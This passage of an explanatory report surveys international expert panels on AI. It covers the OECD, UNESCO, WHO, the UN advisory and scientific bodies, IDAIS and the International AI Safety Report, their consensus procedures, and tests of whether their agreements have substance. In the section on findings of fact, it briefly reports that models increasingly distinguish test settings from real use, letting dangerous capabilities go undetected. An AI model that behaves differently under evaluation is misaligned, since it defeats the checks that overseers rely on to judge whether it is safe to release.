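# What international expert panels on AI have agreed and achieved

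## What the panels are and how to tell real agreement from words

Since the end of 2016, governments, United Nations agencies and scientists have set up international expert panels on artificial intelligence (AI), in which specialists from several countries assess evidence, draft principles or give advice. Most members speak for themselves and not for a government or an employer. The panels differ in size and purpose. More than 50 people helped the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, prepare its AI principles, while a small group of Chinese, Western and other scientists has met since 2023 to sign statements about extreme risks.

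None of these groups can make binding rules. The United Nations says the 40-member Scientific Panel on AI, which its General Assembly appointed in February 2026, "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy". The panel's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), excludes military AI from the panel's work. It requires one summary report a year, which must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and which governments can legally ignore.

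Panels have influence mainly through the texts they write. For example, the OECD's experts agreed on a description of an AI system and the stages of its life cycle, which contributed to the recommendation that the OECD Council adopted on 22 May 2019. Such a recommendation is soft law, meaning that states adopt it but have no legal duty to follow it. To judge the value of such a text, readers need to know who had to agree before it was published and what, if anything, they gave up by agreeing.

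### Who has to agree

Consensus usually means that nobody raised a formal objection, but the panels use the word for quite different procedures. Six arrangements recur.

Sometimes experts draft an agreement and states then adopt it. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, worked this way on the ethics of AI. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021), its Director-General appointed 24 independent experts in March 2020, who wrote a draft and revised it after a worldwide consultation. Delegates from member states then spent more than 40 hours on over 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs before the last formal session, so what UNESCO's General Conference adopted in November 2021 was the states' own negotiated text. The OECD's principles were also drafted by experts and adopted by states. According to AIhub's *Forty-two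 countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019), 36 member countries and six partner countries signed up.

An agency can also publish its experts' advice under its own name without seeking states' agreement. The World Health Organization (WHO) appointed a group on AI in health in September 2019, made up of specialists in ethics, law and technology and people from health ministries. It published its main guidance after the group had deliberated for eighteen months. The group had twenty experts and settled on six principles, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *World Health Organisation releases guidance on the ethics and governance*. The WHO put its reputation behind the guidance, but its publication did not mean that any government had accepted it.

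The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which reviews research on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain that the writers jointly had full discretion over the content and that the chair bears ultimate responsibility. Advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations gave only technical feedback and could not remove text.

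The members of an appointed panel are collectively responsible for its report. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General convened the 39-member High-level Advisory Body on AI for a year, and it called its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a "majority consensus". The later Independent International Scientific Panel on AI claims "a broad consensus" for its *Preliminary Report* (2026). Both groups add that no member need endorse every point. This lets a panel publish despite private disagreement, but it means readers cannot attribute any particular sentence to any particular member.

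Scientists who meet privately need only their own approval to issue a statement. The fifth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) took place in London in 2026, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes participants drafting and signing a statement within three days. Anyone who dislikes such a statement can decline to sign, so the list of names is the evidence of agreement. At a larger conference that Singapore hosted in 2025, more than 100 experts from 11 countries agreed on shared research priorities, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. A second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), followed in July 2026.

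Government experts work under the strictest rule, because each represents a state and any state can object. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that covers arms such as mines and blinding lasers, use such a group to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented the 128 parties from opening treaty negotiations in November 2026. Instead, the parties gave the experts two years to draft a text and put off deciding whether it would be legally binding.

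The table lists the main bodies in the order in which they began work.

| Body | Years | Convener | Size | Who approves the text | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government experts on autonomous weapons | Since 2017 | Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Open to 128 states | All parties, by consensus | Mandate to draft an instrument in 2027–28 |
| OECD expert group | 2018–19 | OECD | More than 50 | OECD Council | OECD AI Principles (2019) |
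| WHO expert group | Since 2019 | WHO Director-General | 20 | WHO | Guidance on AI for health (2021) |
| UNESCO expert group | 2020 | UNESCO Director-General | 24 | UNESCO member states | Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) |
| IDAIS | Since 2023 | Four founding scientists, with the Safe AI Forum | Varies by meeting | Those who sign | Statements from five meetings |
| UN High-level Advisory Body | 2023–24 | UN Secretary-General | 39 | Its members, by "majority consensus" | *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) |
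| *International AI Safety Report* | Since 2023 | Governments at the Bletchley Park summit | More than 100 | Chair and writing team | Reports in 2025 and 2026 |
| Singapore Consensus | Since 2025 | Singapore | More than 100 | Its contributors | Research priorities (2025, 2026) |
| UN Scientific Panel | Since 2026 | UN General Assembly | 40 | Its members, by "broad consensus" | *Preliminary Report* (2026) |

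### The climate model

People who call for a scientific body on AI most often point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set it up in 1988 to review climate science for governments. Its members are governments, and scientists write its assessments. The IPCC calls these assessments "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and the General Assembly's resolution on AI uses almost the same phrase.

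The scientists write two successive drafts and send each out for review. According to the IPCC (2024), they answer every comment in writing, and the answers later become public. They also state in the text how confident they are in a finding, based on the evidence and on how far the scientific literature agrees (IPCC, *Preparing Reports*). Governments then receive the final draft and comment on its Summary for Policymakers, the short version that ministers and journalists are likely to read.

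After that, the governments meet. The IPCC (2024) distinguishes three levels of endorsement. Delegates "approve" the summary line by line until the participating countries agree on the wording, with the authors present to make sure every change fits the underlying chapters. They "adopt" a Synthesis Report, which combines several earlier reports, section by section. They "accept" the long underlying report as comprehensive, objective and balanced, without reviewing it line by line. In principle, then, delegates can soften or remove a sentence in the summary but cannot make the summary contradict the science.

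This slow procedure exists because governments find it awkward to dispute a sentence they have already approved. The chapter *Governmental Approval* quotes Rajendra Pachauri, who chaired the IPCC in 2009, reminding governments that they had approved the panel's report and so had "full ownership of its contents". Researchers cited in the chapter write of the "perceived binding force" of the approved summaries. The summaries are not legally binding, but negotiators can hold other delegates to them.

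The drawback is that a government can keep an inconvenient sentence out. According to the climate journalist Ajit Niranjan, quoted in EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, this happened during the approval of the most recent Synthesis Report. Finland wanted the summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, Saudi Arabia resisted, and the line did not appear. The procedure also takes time. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that an IPCC cycle takes six to seven years and that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

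None of the AI panels that assess evidence has copied the whole procedure. The UN Scientific Panel reports every year, and governments do not approve its findings. One good reason to depart from the procedure is that AI changes quickly. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the length of coding tasks AI agents could reliably complete had roughly tripled within a year, so reports on a six-year cycle would describe systems no longer in use. Oweke argues that heavy government involvement can damage a panel's scientific credibility, but that scientists who work in complete isolation from governments may produce findings that policymakers have no use for.

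### Four tests of substance

Even a text that 40 states approved may have little substance. An agreement has more substance if it is specific, if it burdens someone who accepted it, if rivals accepted it, and if a traceable change in law, money, institutions or behaviour followed. One that passes at least three of these four tests is substantive. An agreement is rhetorical if its wording is so broad that nobody could break it or would have to change anything to keep it.

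Suppose a group of states that includes the United States and China adopts two sentences, both invented for this example. The first is "AI should be trustworthy." The second is "From January 2028, no signatory will permit the release of a general-purpose AI model until a laboratory independent of the developer has tested whether the model helps novices make biological weapons."

An outsider with the facts could tell in most cases whether a signatory had broken the sentence about laboratories, though lawyers would argue over what counts as a release or a novice. Nobody could do the same for "trustworthy", because a company whose chatbot invents court cases could claim to be working towards trustworthiness, and so could its most careful competitor.

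The testing rule would also require sacrifices, though not from every signatory. The United States and China would have to hold back their own companies' products, possibly for months, and might learn things about those products that they would rather not publish. A signatory with no large AI developer would give up next to nothing, so its signature is weak evidence of agreement. The sentence about trustworthiness requires no one to give up anything. In real cases, the negotiating record is a good place to look for signs of sacrifice, because delegates seldom fight over words that they expect to be harmless. At UNESCO, Russia and Iran asked for a reference to domestic legislation in a paragraph on open data, which suggests that they expected the paragraph to constrain them somewhat. The majority refused, partly because the whole recommendation was non-binding anyway, which suggests that the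 constraint was small.

The United States and China signed both sentences, so both pass the test of acceptance by rivals. But the two countries would readily sign "AI should be trustworthy", because neither loses anything if the other signs too. Acceptance by rivals means most when the text also requires them to give something up.

The test of traceable change takes longest to apply. The laboratory rule passes if signatories amend their laws to implement it or pay for new laboratories, but not if developers were already commissioning such tests and simply carry on. A minister may well quote "AI should be trustworthy" in the preamble to a bill, but it would be hard to show that the bill would have been different without it.

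By this crude count, the rule passes four tests, provided that the money and the laws follow, and the platitude passes one. Only the test of specificity can be applied to the wording alone. The others depend on who signed and what they did next, and it is too early to apply the last one to a text only a few months old. Vague principles sometimes prepare the ground for precise ones, and the test of traceable change gives them credit for this, but only once the precise text exists.

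### Findings of fact and rules of conduct

Both invented sentences are about what people should do, but much of what panels write is about what is true. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, and the General Assembly told its Scientific Panel not to prescribe. Nobody can obey or disobey a finding, so the test has to take another form. A finding has substance if it rules out a claim that an interested party would like to make.

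Finland's sentence about fossil fuels would have counted as real agreement. An oil exporter has an interest in leaving other explanations of climate change open, and the sentence would have ruled them out in a document that the exporter's own delegates had approved. Every government could have accepted, without changing its position, a sentence saying that many factors influence the climate.

The *International AI Safety Report* contains both sorts of finding. Bengio and colleagues write that it has become more common for models to tell test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A company that justifies a release by citing its own tests has reason to deny this. They also write that AI progress up to 2030 could slow or plateau, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically. This may be an honest summary of the evidence, and it contradicts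 anyone who claims to know which will happen, but optimists and pessimists can both accept it without changing their views.

The other tests apply with little change. A finding is specific if later evidence could contradict it. For example, the scientists who met in London warned that within a year people outside governments with minimal technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. By the middle of 2027, anyone will be able to check whether they were right. Rivals have accepted a finding when people it embarrasses, or experts from countries that distrust each other, sign it. The traceable change may be a law that cites the finding or a company's decision to alter its testing because of it.

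The procedures differ widely for findings, though. A sentence approved line by line commits every participating government, including any that tried to remove it, while the same sentence in a chair's report commits very few people. Bengio and colleagues state that their report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of the governments that supported it. Uncomfortable findings get into such a report more easily, but governments can also dismiss them more easily.

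## Principles drafted by experts and adopted by states: the OECD and UNESCO

The OECD and UNESCO each asked experts to draft principles for AI and then asked governments to adopt them. The OECD's process took a year, and 42 mostly wealthy countries initially adopted its principles. UNESCO's took two years and won the agreement of 193 states, including China, Russia and Iran. Neither text is legally binding, so their value depends on how governments changed the experts' wording and whether the principles led any country to act differently.

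### The OECD's principles

In May 2018 the OECD's committee on digital policy decided to form an expert group and produce a draft recommendation the following year, according to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's final paper into the draft, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March (OECD, 2019). Ministers adopted it in May.

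Many of the experts were civil servants. The OECD's list of participants includes officials from Sweden's enterprise ministry, Switzerland's communications office, the office of Slovakia's deputy prime minister and a Singaporean regulator. It also includes researchers such as Marko Grobelnik of the Jozef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, who helped to lead the subgroup on what AI is. The overlap between experts and officials probably explains why governments adopted the principles so quickly, since some of the people advising ministers in the spring had spent the winter debating them.

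The first half of the recommendation contains five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI systems, under which AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights, be transparent, be robust and secure, and have someone accountable for it. The second half contains five recommendations to governments, on research funding, digital infrastructure, a favourable policy environment, training and international cooperation. None of the ten has a deadline or a numerical threshold. Governments that wanted their own AI industry were going to fund research and train workers anyway.

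Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania signed as partner countries alongside the OECD's members, according to AIhub. A month later, in June 2019, ministers from the G20, a forum of large economies that includes China, Russia, India and Saudi Arabia, met in Japan and issued AI principles drawn from the OECD's. They wrote that the G20 "supports" the five principles but only "takes note" of the recommendations to governments. Taking note of something is not a commitment, so China endorsed the OECD's description of good AI without promising anything about its own policy.

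The OECD has since revised the text twice, replacing the definition of an AI system in November 2023 and making wider changes in May 2024. Before the second revision, the OECD (2024) reviewed how countries had carried out the recommendation, asked them which risks and opportunities they saw in advanced AI, and proposed a simpler description of the AI life cycle. Ministers then added language on misinformation and a provision that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down systems that behave in undesired ways. An inspector could check whether a system has a mechanism for this, but could not check compliance with most of the 2019 text. However, the ministers qualified the provision with "as appropriate" and "as needed".

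The OECD also absorbed a rival project. In December 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI, modelled on the IPCC. The United States resisted, worried that the panel would hamper innovation and duplicate the OECD's work. It joined only after the plan had become the Global Partnership on AI, which 15 founding members launched in June 2020. The partnership's experts sat in four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. They wrote reports and ran pilot projects, but never asked governments to adopt a common text. China was not a member. In July 2024 the members merged the partnership with the OECD's AI work and kept the partnership's name.

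Governments now have a large say in who advises the OECD on AI. According to the OECD's *About AIGO*, member and partner countries nominate delegates to its working party on AI governance and experts to its wider network, and delegations renew or replace their representatives every year. The European Commission and groups representing business, trade unions, civil society and the internet's technical community also take part in the process.

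### How UNESCO's member states negotiated

In November 2019, UNESCO's General Conference, where all member states vote, asked for a recommendation on the ethics of AI within two years. The 24 experts wrote their first version online in about six weeks in spring 2020, during the pandemic. UNESCO then consulted the public from June to August. It received more than 800 online responses, held regional meetings with over 500 participants and collected more than 50,000 comments in all, according to its *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The experts finished revising by early September. They had about a month and more than 2,000 comments per expert, so they are very unlikely to have considered every comment carefully.

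Governments then took over the text. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) describes the negotiations that followed. Forty-eight member states sent written comments by the end of 2020, and UNESCO's staff worked them into the draft in January and February 2021. In late April about 300 people, representing 102 member states, met online for a week and got through only a small part of it. The chair, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, had persuaded them to discuss only amendments that were important to a country, concerned the substance, did not reopen settled points and preserved "the effectiveness of this non-binding instrument". He then moved the work into informal consultations, which 130 experts from 70 countries attended. The consultations had no power to make decisions, but the same people returned for the formal session in June and approved most paragraphs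 one by one.

The states negotiated by consensus, but no single state had a veto. A delegation that lost an argument could have its concern written into the rapporteur's report, and then the meeting moved on. Three provisions survived objections of this kind. Russia and Iran recorded that protecting whistle-blowers would be meaningless under their laws. Singapore warned that a clause on sharing code that did not say with whom might harm privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity. Japan wanted to keep the discussion open on legal personality for AI systems, which the other delegations wanted to rule out.

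Iran repeatedly asked for a reference to "unilateral coercive measures", the usual diplomatic term for sanctions. The majority replied that sanctions were outside UNESCO's mandate and offered to add the words "including through multilateralism" to the preamble instead. Iran and Russia also tried and failed to delete a reference to the precedence of human rights.

Because the text was non-binding, states had less reason to fight over any one sentence, and the majority could more easily keep the wording it wanted. When Russia asked for the words "on a voluntary basis" in the preamble, several delegations thought them superfluous, but everybody agreed to add them. In the next paragraph, on the duties of companies and others, the delegates declined to weaken the language much, partly because they had just accepted Russia's phrase.

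The United States, home to the leading AI companies, had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and was an observer without a vote when the General Conference adopted the recommendation. It rejoined in July 2023, but in July 2025 the State Department announced that the country would leave again on 31 December 2026. By then, it will have been a member for about three and a half years since the vote.

### What happened to the experts' wording

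The experts' September 2020 draft and UNESCO's *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), which governments settled in June 2021, have the same structure and many identical paragraphs. The differences mostly concern rights, duties and who they apply to.

| Subject | Experts, September 2020 | Governments, June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions made with algorithms | People "have the right to be aware" of them | People "should be fully informed" and able to ask a named employee to correct them |
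| Equity within countries | Governments "are obliged to demonstrate equity" | States "should promote equity" |
| Bias | "All efforts" to avoid it; a "possibility" of remedy | "All reasonable efforts"; "effective remedy should be available" |
| Monitoring of AI systems | By governments, companies, "independent civil society" and others | By "relevant stakeholders as appropriate" |
| Grounds of discrimination | Include sexual orientation, gender identity and indigenous origin | Omit these; add race, colour and descent; end with "any other grounds" |
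| Whistle-blowers | No mention | Protection |
| Life-and-death decisions | Final say for humans | The same, also for decisions that are hard to reverse |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | No mention | AI "should not be used" for either |

Some of the softening has a documented reason. Several states wanted to recognise only the rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so the negotiators kept the word "right" for privacy but removed it wherever the experts had applied it to information about algorithms. In the same paragraph of the text, they gave people access to the reasons for a decision affecting their rights and to an employee with the power to change it, neither of which the experts had proposed.

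The negotiators had more trouble with the list of grounds for discrimination. They could not agree on it in April and left it in brackets. A working group produced a compromise, which the plenary rejected, but the delegates later approved the same list. The approved list no longer included sexual orientation or gender identity. The phrase "any other grounds" may cover both, but a government that does not want to protect gay people can interpret it to exclude them.

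The experts had named one of their four values "living in harmony and peace". By June 2021 it had become "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies", and the word "harmony", a staple of Chinese official language, no longer appeared in the paragraphs beneath it either. The rapporteur's report records no argument about this change, which may have come from the written comments or from the staff's revision.

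Global Partners Digital's *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021) criticised the draft as it stood just before the negotiation. The organisation, which works on human rights and digital policy, thought governments might use "ethics" to get round human-rights law. It also complained that the draft listed about 100 policy recommendations without ranking them, so that impact assessments and human oversight appeared alongside advice on museums and digital training for artists. By August, it was satisfied that the negotiators had grounded the text more firmly in human-rights law, but it still objected to undefined terms such as "just" societies. It also wanted human oversight of any AI decision with legal effects or serious consequences for human rights, whereas governments had agreed only that "as a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI ...".

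### The line on social scoring and mass surveillance

UNESCO's best-known sentence, on social scoring and mass surveillance, seems to have been added during the negotiation. It was not in the experts' September draft, and Global Partners Digital, which had reviewed the April version, welcomed it as new in August. Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour and treating them better or worse accordingly, a practice many Western readers associate with China.

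UN News (2021) reported that UNESCO's recommendation "explicitly bans" the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. "Ban" is too strong, because the wording is "should not" and states apply the recommendation voluntarily. Gabriela Ramos, the UNESCO official in charge, told the press that these technologies were invasive and infringed human rights, but named no country or company, according to the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that some of the states that had just adopted the recommendation were known to use AI for mass surveillance.

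Those states may have given up little by accepting this sentence. The rapporteur's report records reservations by Russia, Iran, Singapore, Japan, the United Kingdom, Poland and Morocco, on matters as small as the capital letters in "Ethical Impact Assessment", but none on this sentence. Governments that operate large camera networks either did not expect it to apply to them or did not expect anyone to enforce it. The negotiators left "social scoring" and "mass surveillance" undefined, and because the text refers to mass surveillance "purposes", a ministry can reply that its cameras exist to catch criminals.

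The sentence put on record that no government was willing to defend social scoring in public, but crediting it with later laws is harder. The European Commission had already proposed a ban on social scoring by public authorities in its draft AI Act, published on 21 April 2021, five days before UNESCO's negotiators first met. That ban has applied across the EU since February 2025 and would very likely exist without UNESCO.

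### How the OECD's definition of AI became law

The OECD's most traceable effect came from its definition of an AI system, which imposes no duty on anybody. The 2019 definition describes a machine-based system that can, for objectives that humans define, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The United States Congress copied this almost word for word into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021. The European Commission borrowed the phrase "human-defined objectives" for its proposed AI Act that April, but tied it to a list of programming techniques.

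In November 2023, while EU legislators were still negotiating the AI Act, the OECD expanded its definition of an AI system to include systems that generate content and systems without explicitly stated objectives. The legislators dropped their list and adopted most of the OECD's new wording. They wrote in the final Act that the definition should be "closely aligned with the work of international organisations". Because the definition determines which products the Act covers, wording from a non-binding text now affects whether European regulators can fine a company.

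In 2026 the UN Scientific Panel on AI wrote its own version for its first report. The table lists the changes, taken from a comparison in Salvaggio (2026), *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*.

| Definition | Who sets the objectives | Autonomy | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Humans | Systems "are designed to operate" with varying levels of it | Predictions, recommendations, decisions |
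| OECD, 2023 | Not stated; objectives are "explicit or implicit" | Systems "vary" in it | Adds content |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Not stated; objectives are "explicit or implicit" | Systems are "designed to operate" with varying levels of it | As OECD, 2023 |
| UN Scientific Panel, 2026 | No mention of objectives | Systems have "varying degrees" of it | Adds actions |

Eryk Salvaggio, who compared the definitions of AI for Tech Policy Press, argues that they have steadily removed the people who make these systems. The OECD's first version referred to them twice, through the objectives that humans define and through the word "designed". The UN panel's version omits both references and describes machines that "perceive, learn and act" and learn from experience. In his view, treating data as a machine's experience encourages policymakers to think of AI as a creature with a life of its own rather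 than a product that a company chose to build in a certain way. He finds the wording at odds with the panel's statement elsewhere in its report that most harm stems from decisions about design and deployment.

He connects the drift to Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and has warned of systems that act in ways their designers did not anticipate. He argues that such warnings, like the industry's own promotion, reflect a fascination with what the system can do, which draws attention away from who set it up to do it. The panel does not appear to have replied publicly.

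He describes the history of the wording correctly, but his inference from wording to responsibility is weaker. When the OECD removed "human-defined", it explained that a system may pick up objectives in training that no person wrote down. Under the older wording, a developer could have argued that such a system was not legally AI, so the deletion arguably brought more companies under the law. The EU Act also dropped "human-defined" from its definition, but it still holds people responsible through detailed duties for "providers", who develop systems or put them on the market, and "deployers", who use them.

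Salvaggio's objection is stronger against the UN panel, whose mandate does not allow it to prescribe duties for anyone. The panel's definition comes without a list of responsible parties. Outsiders cannot tell how much Bengio influenced the wording, because they do not know which of the 40 members wanted it.

UNESCO's experts, by contrast, declined to offer a single definition of AI because they thought it would have to change with the technology. Instead, they described the features of AI that matter ethically. They also insisted that responsibility must always fall on people or existing legal entities. The governments kept this requirement, along with the rule that AI systems should not have legal personality.

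### What countries did afterwards

UNESCO puts its recommendation into practice mainly through the readiness assessment, a review of a country's laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure for AI. The experts proposed it in their draft. Russia wanted UNESCO to carry it out only on request and thought the section on evaluation was premature. As a compromise, UNESCO would work with "interested Member States", so governments can decline a review.

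Chile was the first country to finish UNESCO's AI readiness assessment. According to indicelatam.cl, a Chilean consulting firm did the work in four phases and in less than a year, under contract to UNESCO and in collaboration with a ministry. About 50 countries, 14 of them in Latin America, were using the method at that stage, but Uruguay, the Dominican Republic and Cuba had yet to publish their reports. Reports for Cambodia, El Salvador, Paraguay and India have followed. According to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment* (2026), UNESCO and the Indian government presented India's at the AI summit in New Delhi in 2026.

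Evidence of what changed as a result is thin. The strongest case is Chile, whose government published a revised national AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress in May 2024. The bill sorts AI systems by risk, much as the EU does, so the EU deserves some of the credit. According to the OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026), Cambodia was working on data protection legislation and taking part in South-East Asian talks on AI governance when its assessment came out. Those efforts may owe nothing to UNESCO. In Paraguay, the technology ministry and the science council asked UNESCO for help in 2024. More than 50 people and organisations contributed, according to the digital-rights group TEDIC, and the process at least brought officials, companies and activists together.

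The arrangement does not encourage harsh verdicts, because the government under review has agreed to the assessment and often launches the result. Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* relays a favourable assessment, in which strong data protection and cybersecurity laws make the country a regional leader on readiness. The method does not require a government to disclose whether it practises mass surveillance, or to stop if it does.

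Independent studies comparing countries before and after an assessment would be more conclusive, but they are scarce. The UN Development Programme discusses its own series of national AI assessments, 26 complete and 10 under way, in *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026). It too works in response to government demand. When two UN agencies offer similar advice, tracing a reform to one of them is even harder.

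UNESCO's own follow-up is a further weakness. The UN Joint Inspection Unit's *Review of management and administration* (2026) found that UNESCO has no central system for tracking its governing bodies' decisions, which limits how well those bodies can monitor them. The review covers the whole organisation, not AI specifically. At UNESCO's fourth forum on AI ethics, in Riyadh in September 2026, its deputy head, Asa Regner, said that governance "struggles to keep pace" with AI. Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) reports that delegates were to explore how to put the principles into practice, nearly five years after states adopted them.

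The OECD also relies on its members' own accounts. It maintains a public catalogue of AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, and national contact points can add entries. The catalogue helps readers find out what governments have done, but it cannot show that they did it because of the principles.

### The four tests

The OECD recommendation fails the test of specificity, apart from its definition. Its principles have no thresholds, and the one checkable provision added in 2024 applies only "as appropriate". It also fails the test of cost, because it commits governments mainly to policies they already favoured. It passes the test of acceptance by rivals, though only through the G20, where China and Russia supported the five principles but made no commitments on policy. It clearly passes the test of traceable change, because American and European legislators copied its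 definition into binding law. With two passes out of four, the recommendation falls short of a substantive agreement, but it is more than rhetoric because those laws would read differently without it.

UNESCO's recommendation does best on acceptance by rival states. China, Russia, Iran and the United Kingdom all adopted it, and the main absentee was the United States. Its terms vary in how specific they are. It would be easy to tell whether a country had given an AI system legal personality, but nobody could say with authority what counts as mass surveillance.

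States gave up little by accepting it. Russia and Iran objected on the record to the provisions on whistle-blowers, human rights and evaluation, which suggests that these had some force, but the words "on a voluntary basis" meant that they did not have to comply. There is no recorded objection to the sentence that should have constrained surveillance states most.

UNESCO's recommendation passes the test of traceable change, because UNESCO created an assessment programme that would not exist without it, and Chile revised its policy after going through the assessment. The pass is weaker than the OECD's because the programme has not yet led to a clear case of a government giving up a use of AI that the recommendation condemns. UNESCO's text therefore also passes two tests, with a half-pass for specificity.

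## Expert advice issued by an agency: the WHO on AI in health

Governments softened parts of the UNESCO experts' draft before adopting it. They cannot do the same to the WHO's advice on AI in health, because the agency publishes it without their vote, but they have not promised to follow it.

### How the WHO makes its guidance

Goodman, Litewka and colleagues (2023), in *Global health and big data*, trace the WHO's work on AI to a 2017 consultation on ethics and big data hosted by the University of Miami. They write as insiders, since Kenneth Goodman, a bioethicist at Miami, sat on the expert group whose guidance the WHO published in June 2021, and three of his four co-authors worked for the WHO.

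The WHO counts 20 members in its expert group, but *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022) lists 21 in its acknowledgements. That document is a reissue of the WHO's guidance by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Most members worked for universities, research institutes or non-profit organisations, in countries including Uganda, India, Chile, China and the United States. Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich and Partha Majumder of India's National Institute of Biomedical Genomics chaired the group. A consultant did most of the writing, and WHO officials managed the project.

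No member is listed as working for a company, although Goodman and his co-authors say the group drew on industry. Employees of Google and Tencent did give presentations, and the drug company Takeda sent an observer, as did the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), UNESCO, the OECD and Amnesty International. Another 27 people reviewed the text.

The group's second major text was the WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024), which covers large multimodal models, which accept text, images and other data and can produce several kinds of output. The outside experts, reviewers and contributors all declared their interests, and the WHO judged none of these interests significant. The acknowledgements do not list them, so readers cannot check that judgement.

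The same 21 people worked on both texts. The first took 18 months, and the second took about four months of fortnightly meetings. They saved time by applying the 2021 principles to the new models instead of debating the principles again. An annex says they worked by consensus, but does not define the word or record any objection.

### Six principles and the arguments beneath them

The table sets out the six principles of 2021, with an example of what the experts drew from each.

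| Principle | What the experts asked for |
|---|---|
| Protect human autonomy | People keep control of medical decisions and give informed consent |
| Promote well-being, safety and the public interest | Tools meet standards of safety and accuracy before use, and developers keep monitoring them |
| Ensure transparency, explainability and intelligibility | Developers publish enough about a tool for public debate before its release |
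| Foster responsibility and accountability | Patients and clinicians supervise at set points, and people who suffer harm get redress |
| Ensure inclusiveness and equity | Tools work for under-represented groups and in poorer countries |
| Promote responsive and sustainable AI | Hospitals keep checking a tool and stop using it if it fails |

The headings of the WHO's principles were easy to agree on because the group derived them from four requirements it considered uncontroversial: avoid harm, do good, treat people fairly and respect their choices. Medical students learn much the same list. The group also had many earlier examples to draw on. Goodman and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis that had already compared 36 sets of AI principles, and they say the WHO's were the first with international scope written specifically for health.

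A hospital could cite the guidance to support either keeping medical decisions in human hands or handing some of them to machines. Under the principle of autonomy, the group wrote that humans should remain in "full control" of medical decisions. In a later chapter, it accepted that handing a specific, well-defined decision to a machine may be "entirely justified" if there is compelling clinical evidence that the machine does better, and warned that keeping such decisions in human hands could cause avoidable deaths.

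The group had similar trouble with explanations. Some AI systems are accurate even though nobody, including their developers, can say how they reach a result. The group acknowledged a possible trade-off between explainability and accuracy, and its principle asks for explainability only "to the extent possible". It pointed out that doctors already prescribe treatments whose mechanism they do not understand. It also made a sensible suggestion, more useful than the principle itself, that it may matter more for clinicians to know how developers validated a system and whether a patient falls within the conditions they tested.

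The group could not name one party to blame for errors. Doctors do not control the algorithm, may not understand it and often did not choose it, so the group thought it unfair to hold them solely responsible. Exempting them completely would encourage them to accept whatever the machine recommends without question. Developers can reply that the system changed in ways they could not foresee, and hospitals can say that they relied on the developer. The group proposed collective responsibility, under which everyone involved in developing and deploying a tool is accountable for it, whatever their intentions. It conceded that the law in most countries had not settled the matter.

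The group doubted that patients could still meaningfully consent to every use of their data. It also noted that doctors had no precedent for asking patients' permission to use a diagnostic technology. In a case study, three legal scholars, one of them a member of the group, argued that doctors who consult an AI system should nevertheless tell their patients.

Sometimes AI should not be used at all. In 2017 the Argentine province of Salta agreed with Microsoft to use AI to predict which adolescents would become pregnant, and the system's backers put its accuracy at 86 per cent. Local experts found that the developers had tested the system on almost the same data they had used to train it. The data also came from a survey that asked whether a girl was pregnant at the time, so the developers could not use it to show who would become pregnant later. Maria Paz Canales, the group member who wrote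 up the case, noted that other Argentine provinces, Brazil and Colombia went on using the system.

### Recommendations on large models

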